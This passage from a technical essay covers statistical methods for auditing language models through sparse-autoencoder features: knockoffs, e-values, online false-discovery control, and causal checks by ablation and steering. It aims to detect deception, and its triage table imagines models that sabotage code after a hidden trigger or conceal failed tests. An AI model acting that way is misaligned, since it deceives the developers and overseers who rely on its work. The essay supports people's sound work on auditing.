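The guarantee depends on good knockoffs, but a Gaussian distribution fits sparse activations poorly. One of the top features fires on only 5.2% of sentences and is exactly zero on the rest. Its Gaussian knockoff takes small positive and negative values and is almost never exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures this error by comparing how likely a feature and its knockoff are to take two particular values with how likely they are to take the same values swapped. With perfect knockoffs, the two likelihoods are equal. Here, the real feature can be zero while its knockoff is −0.02, but the reverse is impossible because the autoencoder's activations are never negative. A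 feature may therefore beat its knockoff because the knockoff is a poor copy. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in the abstract but later says that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality.

The construction also uses the same *s* for every feature and caps it at twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. One pair of near-duplicate features can make that eigenvalue tiny, and then every knockoff is almost identical to its original. This would reduce power across the whole dictionary.

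The activity filter is a more serious problem for audits. It discards 98.4% of the dictionary, starting with the features that fire rarely or weakly, so the 25% figure applies only to the most active features. The filter would probably discard a feature for a hidden trigger. Two of the ten strongest results come from features that fire on less than 7% of sentences, so rarer features may well have carried information too.

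As further evidence, Enkhbayar reports that the selected features have an average *W* of 0.363, which is 5.4 times the average magnitude of *W* among the rejected features (0.067). But the method selects features for their high *W*, so some gap is inevitable. If all 512 values were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the average of the top quarter would still be about twice the average magnitude of the rest, which is the bottom of the two-to-three range that Enkhbayar calls "meaningful".

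A classifier's 77.4% accuracy is also hard to interpret, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences. Enkhbayar writes in one place that the classifier used all 1,024 inputs and in another that it used only the selected features. The difference matters because, on random labels, an ordinary least-squares classifier with 1,024 unrelated inputs would get about 72% of 4,096 training sentences right, while one with 129 would get about 57%. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression would lower both numbers, but a test on new sentences would have shown how much of the 77.4% came from overfitting.

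FDR control limits false discoveries, not missed ones, so an unselected feature is not necessarily noise. The paper's counts suggest that the method missed some relevant features. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive *W* and 180 did not. If the knockoffs were valid, null features would be positive and negative about equally often, so the excess of 152 would have to come from relevant features. If a tenth of the 129 selected features were false, about 116 would be relevant, which leaves at least a few dozen relevant features among those the paper describes as noise.

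Enkhbayar also reads strongly negative values of *W* as a sign that a feature is misleading. Null features produce negative values by chance, and the method uses those values to estimate its errors.

### Evidence that accumulates

The knockoff test still assumes that the auditor collects a fixed amount of data. But an auditor might ablate a feature on 50 prompts, look at the result and run 50 more if it seems promising. An ordinary p-value isn't valid when the auditor does this. If an auditor tests a false flag after each of ten equal batches and accepts it as soon as p < 0.05, the chance of accepting it is about 19%. With unlimited data, the auditor would eventually accept every false flag.

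An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values count against the null hypothesis. One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis and record how the stake grows.

In an invented example, the null hypothesis is that removing a feature is no more likely to lower the probability of a deceptive answer than to raise it. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and runs the model on new prompts, with and without the feature. Whenever the probability falls, the auditor multiplies the stake by 1.5, and whenever it rises, by 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, the stake doesn't grow on average. If the probability falls on 80% of prompts, the stake grows quickly:

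| Prompts | Probability fell | Probability rose | e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 41 |
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 263 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 1,685 |

A running stake of this kind is called an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). The auditor can therefore check after every prompt, stop as soon as the e-value reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of accepting a false flag.

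Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that weak evidence remains useful. An auditor who gets an e-value of 3 in a small pilot and 100 in a follow-up on new prompts can multiply them to get 300. Multiplying is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the first result was. Averaging e-values is always valid. A p-value of 0.1 from a pilot is much harder to reuse, particularly when the pilot's result prompted the follow-up.

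### Choosing a cut-off for e-values

Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version, e-BH, sorts the *m* e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which

*e*₍ₖ₎ ≥ *m* / (*k*α)

It then accepts the *k* flags with the largest e-values. For 10,000 flags and a 10% target, a flag needs an e-value of 100,000 to pass alone but only 1,000 if 100 flags pass together. Because the stake in the betting example multiplies, it typically reaches 1,000 after about 37 prompts and 100,000 after about 62.

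The procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values, and *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the short proof. An accepted false flag adds 1/*k* to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value is at least *m*/(*k*α), so 1/*k* is at most α/*m* times that e-value. The e-value averages at most 1, so each false flag adds at most α/*m* on average, and *m* false flags add at most α. The proof doesn't use the relationship between one e-value and another, so an auditor can apply the procedure to features that fire together without the correction that divides a 10% target by 9.8.

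The main cost is power. Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, note that the procedure's actual FDR is often far below the target. The running example, with 100 real flags among 10,000 and a 10% target, gives a sense of the difference. The e-values here are likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under the real effect and under no effect, and the auditor is assumed to know the size of the real effect:

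| Data per test | Benjamini–Hochberg: real flags accepted | False | e-BH: real flags accepted | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 13 | 1 or 2 | usually none | usually none |
| doubled | 62 | 7 | 29 | fewer than 1 |
| four times as much | 97 | 11 | 86 | fewer than 1 |

E-values are a poor choice when the amount of data is fixed and modest. Their advantage is that the auditor can keep testing the promising flags and drop the rest without losing the error guarantee. Converting ordinary p-values into e-values would lose much of this benefit. One valid conversion, *p*^(−1/2) − 1, turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of only 99.

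Stopping at the right time is harder with many flags than with one. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows that an auditor can regret collecting more data. With two flags and a 10% target, e-BH accepts both if each e-value is at least 10, or one alone if its e-value is at least 20. Suppose the first flag has an e-value of 15 and the second has 5. After more prompts, the first has fallen to 5 and the second has risen to 15. e-BH accepts neither, though it would have accepted both if the auditor had stopped testing the first flag when its e-value was 15 and continued testing the second.

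Using the highest e-value that each flag has ever reached can break the FDR guarantee when flags are correlated. Tavyrikov and colleagues construct an example in which the FDR is about 8% higher than the target (10.8% instead of 10%, for instance). They restore the guarantee by shrinking each peak *E*, for example to √*E* − 1. A flag that needs an e-value of 297 must then reach about 88,800, which doubles the number of prompts in the betting example. In their simulation of 200 correlated tests, the FDR stayed below the target even without the adjustment. The extra prompts seem hard to justify for an auditor who can tolerate a slightly higher error rate, although other kinds of dependence might cause violations larger than 8%.

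Averaging e-values can also make knockoffs more stable. A program draws knockoffs at random, so a second run may select different features, and Enkhbayar reports only one seed. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, repeat the procedure, convert each run's results into e-values and average them. In one run, a selected feature gets an e-value of

(number of features) / (1 + number with *W* ≤ −τ)

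and a rejected feature gets 0. In Enkhbayar's run, each selected feature would have an e-value of at least 43, and the bar for 129 findings is about 40. A feature that passed in only half of the runs would average little more than 20 and would probably be rejected. In Ren and Barber's simulations, this method had a much lower FDR than ordinary knockoffs and similar power when effects were strong, but it lost some power when they were weak.

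### Six features among 89

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a poster at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, Khera applies e-values to autoencoder features. Khera runs the model with and without each candidate feature, builds an e-process from each feature's paired results, and uses e-BH to choose which features to accept. The null hypothesis is the causal claim that the model does not need the feature for the task.

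The test case was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Khera tested 89 candidates at a 5% target and accepted six. Five of them have published interpretations that fit the task. For six findings, the bar is

89 / (6 × 0.05) ≈ 297

so every accepted feature had an e-value of at least 297. In the betting example, that would take about 31 prompts. A feature that passed alone would have needed 1,780.

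Khera also ran the method on a synthetic task with known answers, and it made no false discoveries under any of ten seeds. This is consistent with the guarantee, but since the target FDR was 5%, it also suggests that the method could have accepted more.

Gaussian knockoffs found nothing on the same GPT-2 data, but this may not mean that e-values are better. If Khera used knockoff+, the 20-feature minimum could explain the result. At a 5% target, knockoff+ must accept at least 20 of the 89 candidates or none, so it could not have returned only six features, however strong they were. The original knockoff threshold omits the added 1 and has no such minimum. If Khera used that version, the cause could be a poor Gaussian fit or a difference in what the methods test. Knockoffs test whether a feature predicts the outcome, while Khera's method tests whether the model depends on it.

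A fairer comparison would use knockoffs that are zero as often as the features they copy, and either a task with many more than 20 real features or a looser target. Until someone runs it, Khera's result is good evidence that e-values can confirm a few features, but little evidence of how e-values compare with knockoffs.

### Certifying the size of an effect

An auditor can't tell from a small e-value whether an effect is absent or the data are too few, or work out the effect's size from a large one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same betting idea to bound the size of an effect.

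The auditor first states exactly what the claim is about: which prompts, which interventions and which score between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest, θ, is the average score over those prompts and interventions. For every possible average *m*, the auditor then bets against the hypothesis that θ equals *m*:

*K*ₙ(*m*) = the product of 1 + λₜ(*Y*ₜ − *m*) over the first *n* results

Here *Y*ₜ is the score on result *t*, and λₜ is the size of the bet, which the auditor chooses before seeing that score. If θ = *m*, then *K*ₙ(*m*) is an e-process. At the 95% level, the auditor rules out every *m* for which *K*ₙ(*m*) reaches 20, and the remaining values form an interval. With at least 95% probability, the interval contains the true average at every moment, so the auditor can stop whenever it is narrow enough.

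Asiaee tested this on the same GPT-2 task. The intervention starts with a corrupted prompt, on which the model no longer favours the right name as strongly, and restores the activations of a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to their values on the original prompt. If *g* is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the score is

recovery = (*g* after restoring − *g* corrupted) / (*g* original − *g* corrupted)

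with values outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. The number of samples needed depends on how far the true recovery is above the level being certified:

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Samples to certify 90% | Samples to certify 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 97.0% | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 97.1% | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

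An older method, which ignores how much the scores vary, needed 1,875 samples to certify 90% for the 13 heads and could not certify 95% within 2,000. The reduction in samples is large enough to make continuous monitoring practical. However, the table has no null control, because Asiaee doesn't report the recovery from restoring randomly chosen heads. The table therefore shows that recovery is high, but not that it is higher than randomly chosen heads would give.

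A second experiment shows how much a certified agreement rate depends on the stated interventions. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, keeping those whose activations varied most. The test swaps some of the remaining activations between images and checks whether the full and reduced networks still agree. When each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%. An auditor could report either number, so the report should also state which intervention was used.

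Auditors often want to concentrate on prompts or interventions that have already exposed failures. Asiaee's method allows this by weighting each result by its probability under the stated plan divided by its probability under the plan the auditor actually followed. The weighted average then still refers to the original claim. In practice, adaptive sampling didn't save samples. Establishing that a poor reduction had less than 70% agreement took a median of 118 samples with a plan that learned from earlier failures, and 88 with ordinary random sampling. Certifying a good reduction took a median of 3,800 samples with the adaptive plan and 1,217 with random sampling. These medians come from only five seeds and vary widely, but they give no reason to expect savings from adaptive sampling.

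The error guarantee held under monitoring. In each of 500 runs, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% interval contained the true average in 96.6% of the runs.

These guarantees cover one claim at a time. When testing many components, Asiaee divides the error level by the number of components, and names e-BH as the next step. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, raise the separate concern that neither knockoffs nor ablation tests establish what a different intervention on the same feature would do.

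### New models and an open-ended list of tests

Suppose a developer tests each new model for one change, such as whether its test-awareness features are stronger than its predecessor's. If nothing ever changes and each test uses the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent tests, one per release, is 64%. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure can't set the cut-off, because it needs all the p-values at once, and the developer must decide about each model before the next one exists.

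Online methods set the threshold for each test using only the results so far. One of the best known is LORD, which Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari devised. It works like a budget. Each test spends some of the permitted error, and each discovery earns some back, because a longer list of discoveries can contain more false ones at the same FDR. In a common version, the threshold for test *t* is

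αₜ = *w*₀γₜ + (α − *w*₀)γ₍ₜ₋τ₁₎ + α(γ₍ₜ₋τ₂₎ + γ₍ₜ₋τ₃₎ + …)

where α is the target, *w*₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the tests that produced discoveries. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, … add up to 1 and determine how quickly the auditor spends each part of the budget.

In an invented example, the target is 10%, the starting budget is 0.05, and the auditor spends half of what remains of each part on every test (γ is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on):

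| Release | Threshold | p-value | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.30 | no |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.04 | no |
| 3 | 0.0063 | 0.002 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0281 | 0.02 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0641 | 0.04 | yes |

The thresholds add up to about 0.136, so the auditor should expect at most that many false discoveries. Dividing this sum by the three discoveries gives an estimated FDP of 4.5%, and the rule always keeps this estimate at or below the target.

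Releases 2 and 5 have the same p-value, but only release 5 triggers an alarm, because discoveries in releases 3 and 4 had refilled the budget. This is awkward for a safety test, because a developer with a long record of clean models would have the strictest threshold when something finally went wrong. After nine clean releases in this example, the tenth would need a p-value below 0.00005. A slower spending schedule makes the thresholds fall less steeply but lowers the first ones. An auditor could also earn budget by testing for changes that are obviously real and harmless, much as harmless findings loosen the cut-off in a single audit. The stream should therefore contain only tests whose discoveries matter about equally.

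SAFFRON, a later method by Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues, saves budget by estimating how many of the tests are null, much as Storey's method does. With a dividing line at 0.5, a test with a smaller p-value uses none of the budget, and a test with a larger one uses twice its threshold. If every null hypothesis is true, about half the p-values are above 0.5, so SAFFRON uses about as much budget as LORD. If many effects are real, fewer tests use any budget and the auditor can set higher thresholds. This would help very little in a stream like the running example, where 99% of flags are false.

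The standard guarantees for both methods require each null p-value to be valid given the earlier results. This is doubtful because successive models often share training data and auditors may reuse prompts or a dictionary. Online methods for e-values can avoid the problem. In one simple version, the auditor counts test *t* as a discovery if its e-value is at least 1/(αγₜ(*R* + 1)), where *R* is the number of earlier discoveries. With the same spending schedule, the third release would need an e-value of 80 if the first two had produced no discoveries. The guarantee holds under any dependence between the e-values, and the proof is almost the same as for e-BH. As Tavyrikov and colleagues explain, "online" in this literature usually means that new hypotheses arrive over time, while an e-process handles new data for an existing hypothesis. A 2023 framework by Xu and Ramdas combines the two, which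 is closer to what an auditor of successive models needs.

Evidence from an old model can also inform the audit of a new one. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes using e-values as weights for p-values from a different dataset. If the two sets of evidence are independent, an auditor can divide each feature's new p-value by its old e-value and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A feature with strong evidence in the old model then needs less evidence in the new one, while a feature with an old e-value below 1 needs more.

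Most audits raise thousands of flags per release, and testing them one by one with LORD would use up the error budget on the first model unless discoveries were frequent. It makes more sense to apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure or e-BH within each release and reserve online control for a few questions the auditor asks about every model.

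## Testing whether a flagged feature changes behaviour

A feature can pass a strict statistical test and have no influence on the behaviour it tracks. Suppose a feature fires whenever a false sentence has just appeared in an answer. It will fire on nearly every deceptive answer, on old prompts and new ones, so it might make a good lie detector. But switching it off won't make the model honest, because the false sentence is already in the answer when the feature fires. An auditor who wants to explain or remove the deception needs a feature that helps to cause it. Khera's method looks for such features by ablating each candidate, but most of the other tests only compare a feature's activity with the model's behaviour.

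### Four ways to test for influence

Besides steering and ablation, auditors can test for influence with patching and gradient-based attribution. Ablation can set a feature's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt.

Patching is more targeted. The auditor runs the model on one prompt that it answers honestly and another that it answers deceptively, then copies a feature's activation from the first run into the second. If the second answer becomes honest, the feature accounts for at least part of the difference.

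All three methods need a separate run for each feature on each prompt. Gradient-based attribution needs less computation because it uses a backward pass, the calculation developers use during training to work out how each internal number affects the output. One pass gives the output's sensitivity to every activation, and multiplying these sensitivities by the change an intervention would make predicts its effect. For 10,000 flagged features and 100 prompts, ablation takes a million runs, while attribution takes 100 backward passes.

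| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result can mean, besides no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Pushing the model in this direction changes its behaviour | The auditor chose the wrong layer or strength |
| Ablation | The model's answers to these prompts depend on the feature | Other components compensated, or the feature did not fire on these prompts |
| Patching | The feature accounts for part of the difference between two prompts | Several features produce the difference together |
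| Gradient-based attribution | A small change to the feature would change the output | Only a large change has an effect |

### Why a strong score may not predict an effect

Guo and colleagues measured how often statistical evidence about a feature agrees with the effect of intervening on it. They used four models, each with its own sparse autoencoder: GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. The eleven tasks each had one correct answer, such as a country's capital or the sum of two numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. Their main selection method was a test of feature importance that allows for correlated features, followed by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% within each task. A careful auditor would probably have accepted the features this method flagged.

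In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a 34.9% probability as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The importance test had accepted 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability to 35.3%, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the second edit changed the activations only a quarter as much. A gradient calculation predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured cases where gradients had done well. Only this case met the rule. The example shows that a higher-ranked feature can have a smaller effect, but not how often this happens.

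The underlying difficulty is mathematical. The effect of a small intervention, averaged over prompts, is

α = E[ Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*) ]

where *H* stands for the model's activations, *F*(*H*) for the output of interest and Δ(*H*) for the change that the intervention makes to the activations. The gradient ∇*F*(*H*) gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation.

Correlations, rank tests and probes use only the values of *H* and *F*(*H*) on ordinary prompts. Suppose that two activations are always equal and that the output copies the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. If the output copied the first activation instead, the data would be the same. More prompts of the same kind would not distinguish these two cases, but changing either activation alone would.

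Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary prompts only show how the output changes along directions in which the activations naturally vary. If an intervention moves the activations in any other direction, then for a broad class of output functions the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their experiments, over 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. This is almost inevitable when each group of comparable prompts has at most eleven members and the activations have thousands of dimensions. An auditor with access to the model can avoid this limit by computing the gradient.

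To compare the two kinds of evidence, the researchers ablated one feature at a time and predicted each effect twice, once from the gradient and once from a linear probe relating the output to the feature's direction at the last token of the prompt. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient-based prediction had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

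The probe scored worse than chance mainly because it often predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Many features fire only earlier in the prompt, at positions this probe does not read. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt avoided most of these misses, but they still disagreed with the gradient on the sign for 16 to 54% of features and typically overstated the effect's size severalfold.

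The choice of evidence also changes which features an auditor would pick. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method gave its top rank to the feature with the largest steering effect. For small pushes, the gradient did so in all 28 and the importance test in four, about as many as random choice would. When the push was five times the feature's largest natural activation, the gradient did so in only five. The gradient is therefore good for screening features for small interventions but unreliable for strong steering.

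The researchers also ablated sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes. They also had larger effects than those chosen by the importance test in 23 of the 28, but that result was inconclusive once the researchers allowed for variation between tasks. Each task has a known answer whose probability the gradient can track. To apply the method to deception in a long reply, which has no such answer, an auditor would first need a numerical stand-in for deception.

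Other studies also find that a feature's activity poorly predicts its effect on a model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish features that match the text a model reads from features that match their own effect on the text it writes. Features of the first kind steer relatively badly, even when they look relevant to the concept. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that, across 50 behaviours, the gap in activation between positive and negative examples explains about 0.2% of the variation in steering success.

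### Layer, strength and damage

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried steering with public sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

Small changes in steering strength also changed the model's answers. The researchers steered a feature labelled as the effects of coffee on health and had the model continue "My favorite drink is". At strength 5 the model named coffee, at 6 it named hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin at every strength they tried.

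The labels were also unreliable. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently. One responded to the letters "coff", and when the researchers turned it down in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided the word "coffin" and used words such as "casket".

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not a representative sample. Each example also relies on a single continuation, sampled with some randomness from a fixed seed. A small change in almost any direction might have turned baseball into soccer, which is hard to rule out without random directions for comparison. Still, an auditor who tested the tennis feature only at strength 1 would have dismissed a feature that does affect the answer.

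In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma models. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects on language, ability and safety generally grew along with the intended effect. With prompts in four languages other than English, the intended effect mostly survived on the smaller model, but responses lost more relevance than with English prompts for 11 of the 13 methods listed.

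An auditor can mistake this damage for success, because the rate of deceptive answers falls to zero if an ablation makes the model write gibberish. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) addresses this by using a language model to label each answer as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. These labels matched a human annotator's 94% of the time.

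### Components that compensate

An ablation can also fail because other parts of the model compensate for the loss. The best-studied case is the name-completion task that Khera and Asiaee gave to GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

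Testing heads one at a time would therefore underrate both groups. Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect with the main heads in place and again with them removed, and look for candidates whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers instead removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was not simply responding to damage. The auditor must already know the main heads to use this method.

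Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They argue that some components push against the main one all the time, and that this opposition fades when the main signal disappears. To test this, they gradually weakened the signal on a true-or-false task. A backup that switched on would have stayed flat and then risen, but 68 of 81 downstream components in four models changed roughly linearly. On this account, different kinds of ablation are different doses of one intervention, so two auditors who both report removing a feature may have removed different amounts of it.

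Under either explanation, an auditor shouldn't dismiss a feature just because one ablation had no effect. Near-duplicate features could mask each other's effects in the same way, so it makes sense to ablate them together and to try several doses.

### Errors in scoring the answers

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an intervention has changed the behaviour. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), such judges' labels matched human annotators' labels about 82% of the time. Suppose a judge correctly labels 82% of deceptive answers and 82% of honest ones, and an ablation lowers the true rate of deception from 30% to 10%. The measured rate will fall from about 37% to 24%, which is 13 points instead of 20, and collecting more answers won't correct this error.

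Errors that depend on the intervention are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. If steering makes the answers odd and the judge labels odd answers as deceptive, deception will seem to rise. The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the result. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), one steering method beat another in 40%, 48% or 66% of 50 comparisons, depending on the wording.

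Multiple-choice answers can be scored without a judge, but steering may move the model towards an answer's letter or position instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an average steering effect of 4.94 standardised units with the original answer format and practically zero when the format was reversed.

Effects on multiple-choice questions may also fail to carry over to free text. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used multiple-choice questions to choose steering interventions for seven behaviours in four models, then tested three of them in free text on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering for sycophancy still worked in both directions, lowering the score from 2.29 to 1.35 or raising it to 2.77. But steering for hallucination in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, which looks more like general damage than control over hallucination.

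### Why the largest effects shrink on a retest

Even with perfect scoring, the features with the largest effects in a screen will usually show smaller effects when the auditor retests them on new prompts. A feature ranks highly partly because of its true effect and partly because of luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat.

In an invented example, an auditor ablates 1,000 features and compares 50 answers with each feature to 50 without it. The model deceives about half the time, so each measured change has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Ten of the features really do reduce deception, by 20 points each, and the rest have no effect. The auditor keeps the 20 features with the largest measured reductions:

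| Features in the top 20 | Number | Average reduction in the screen | Average reduction on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true effect | 15 or 16 | 25 points | 0 points |
| True effect of 20 points | 4 or 5 | 29 points | 20 points |
| All | 20 | 26 points | about 4 points |

A report based only on the screen would overstate the average effect sixfold. The measured effects in the two groups differ by only four points, so their size would hardly help the auditor tell the groups apart.

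The amount of shrinkage depends on the number of candidates and how noisy the measurements are. Raj's interventions raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 points on the data used to choose them and 12.4 points on new data. Luck contributed little to the first figure because Raj had chosen among a modest number of layers and strengths for each behaviour, and the effects were large compared with the noise.

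The results on side effects replicated less well. Under the strictest limit, Raj chose 24 interventions that appeared to lower scores by no more than one percentage point on any of three ability tests. On new questions, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only nine also stayed within the limit. Some of the others may have failed only because the new data were too imprecise to rule out a larger loss.

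### Confirming a short list

Raj's procedure is a good model for an audit because the choice of intervention was final before the test began, and a failure never led to a new choice. For a short list of flagged features, a similar protocol could be:

1. Record each feature, the intervention and its strength, the scoring rule, and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Collect new prompts, including some with new wording and formats.
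3. Run the intervention and score the answers without telling the judge which ones come from the altered model. Count broken answers separately.
4. Repeat the test with random directions of equal size.
5. Repeat it on unrelated prompts.
6. Correct for the number of features tested, and report the failures along with the successes.

The auditor should test a feature on prompts with new wording, because the feature may respond to a template. Guo and colleagues split their prompts at random, so their evaluation prompts often used the same templates as the selection prompts. An auditor who steers a feature should also do so in both directions. Turning the CCP alignment feature up and down moved Qwen's answers in opposite ways, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do.

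Random directions are a necessary control because any strong push can change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The tested direction had a much larger effect, but the random one would also have looked like a finding against a baseline of zero. A single random direction may also be unusual, so Raj used 20 for each intervention. In another control, Raj scaled random directions until they disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. The average effect of the random directions was close to zero in both controls. For an ablation, the equivalent control is to ablate other features that are about as active as the flagged one.

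Tests on unrelated prompts show whether an intervention has a specific effect or weakens the model in general. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures steering on text where a feature fires strongly, on random text, and on text where it fires weakly or not at all. The last kind is of no use for zero-ablation, since setting an activation of zero to zero changes nothing. The auditor should also include difficult tasks, because an intervention that weakens the model's reasoning may also make it worse at deceiving. Raj chose interventions that lowered scores on the ability tests by at most three points, but they still lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 10 points on average. That loss was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases.

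As in the earlier retest of 575 flags, the correction in step 6 needs to cover only the features being retested. For a short list, the auditor can reasonably limit the chance of even one false confirmation. Holm's method compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction can change the verdict. At one steering strength in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the 95% intervals for both directions excluded zero, but the corrected p-values were 0.0549, so neither result counted as significant.

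In the invented example, suppose the auditor retests each of the 20 features on 400 new answers, 200 with the feature and 200 without it. A feature with a true effect of 20 points has about an 88% chance of passing even the strictest threshold, 0.05/20. The auditor would confirm about four real features, with roughly a 4% chance of confirming a false one. The retest takes 8,000 answers, compared with 100,000 for the screen.

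Testing random directions adds to the computation. The auditor would need 399 of them to show by ranking alone that a feature has a larger effect than they do, at a p-value of 0.0025. Raj uses only 20 and treats the comparison as descriptive. An auditor could reasonably do the same and take the p-values from the variation between prompts.

If a feature fails the confirmation test, the auditor may try another intervention strength or layer, but this tests a new claim and needs new prompts. Adjusting the intervention until the feature passes on the same prompts would bring back the selection bias that the test is meant to remove.

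## Deciding which flags to examine first

An auditor can put 20 features through a careful confirmation test, but not 10,000. After the test, somebody has to read the answers, decide whether the behaviour is a problem and explain it to the developer. Triage means choosing which flags get this attention. It is easiest to treat as dividing a fixed number of review hours among the flags.

### What a review is worth

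Suppose a flag has probability *p* of being real, finding it would avert harm *B*, and reviewing it costs *c*, with harm and cost in the same units. An auditor who skips the flag gives up an expected benefit of *pB*. An auditor who reviews it pays *c* whether or not the flag turns out to be real. The review is therefore worth doing when

*p* · *B* > *c*

If reviewing a flag takes effort valued at 2 units and could avert harm valued at 1,000 units, the review is worth doing for any flag with more than a 0.2% chance of being real.

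Both *p* and *B* are easy to overestimate. A flag is only worth acting on if the pattern exists, the label is right, the feature affects behaviour and the behaviour is a problem. The local false discovery rate accounts only for chance, so a flag with a local rate of 21% has at most a 79% chance of meeting all four conditions. *B* is the harm averted by finding the problem now, which may be much less than the harm the behaviour could do. For example, *B* is small if an ordinary safety test would catch the same behaviour next week.

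When there are too few hours for every worthwhile review, the auditor should rank flags by expected benefit per hour, *pB*/*t*, where *t* is the length of the review. Moving an hour from a flag with a low ratio to one with a high ratio always raises the total. Here are five invented flags:

| Flag | Probability real | Harm averted | Hours | Expected benefit | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
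| A: uses more tables | 90% | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B: flatters users | 50% | 20 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| C: sabotages code after a hidden trigger | 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| D: conceals failed software tests | 30% | 60 | 2 | 18 | 9.0 |
| E: helps with weapons if asked in an unusual format | 0.4% | 2,000 | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |

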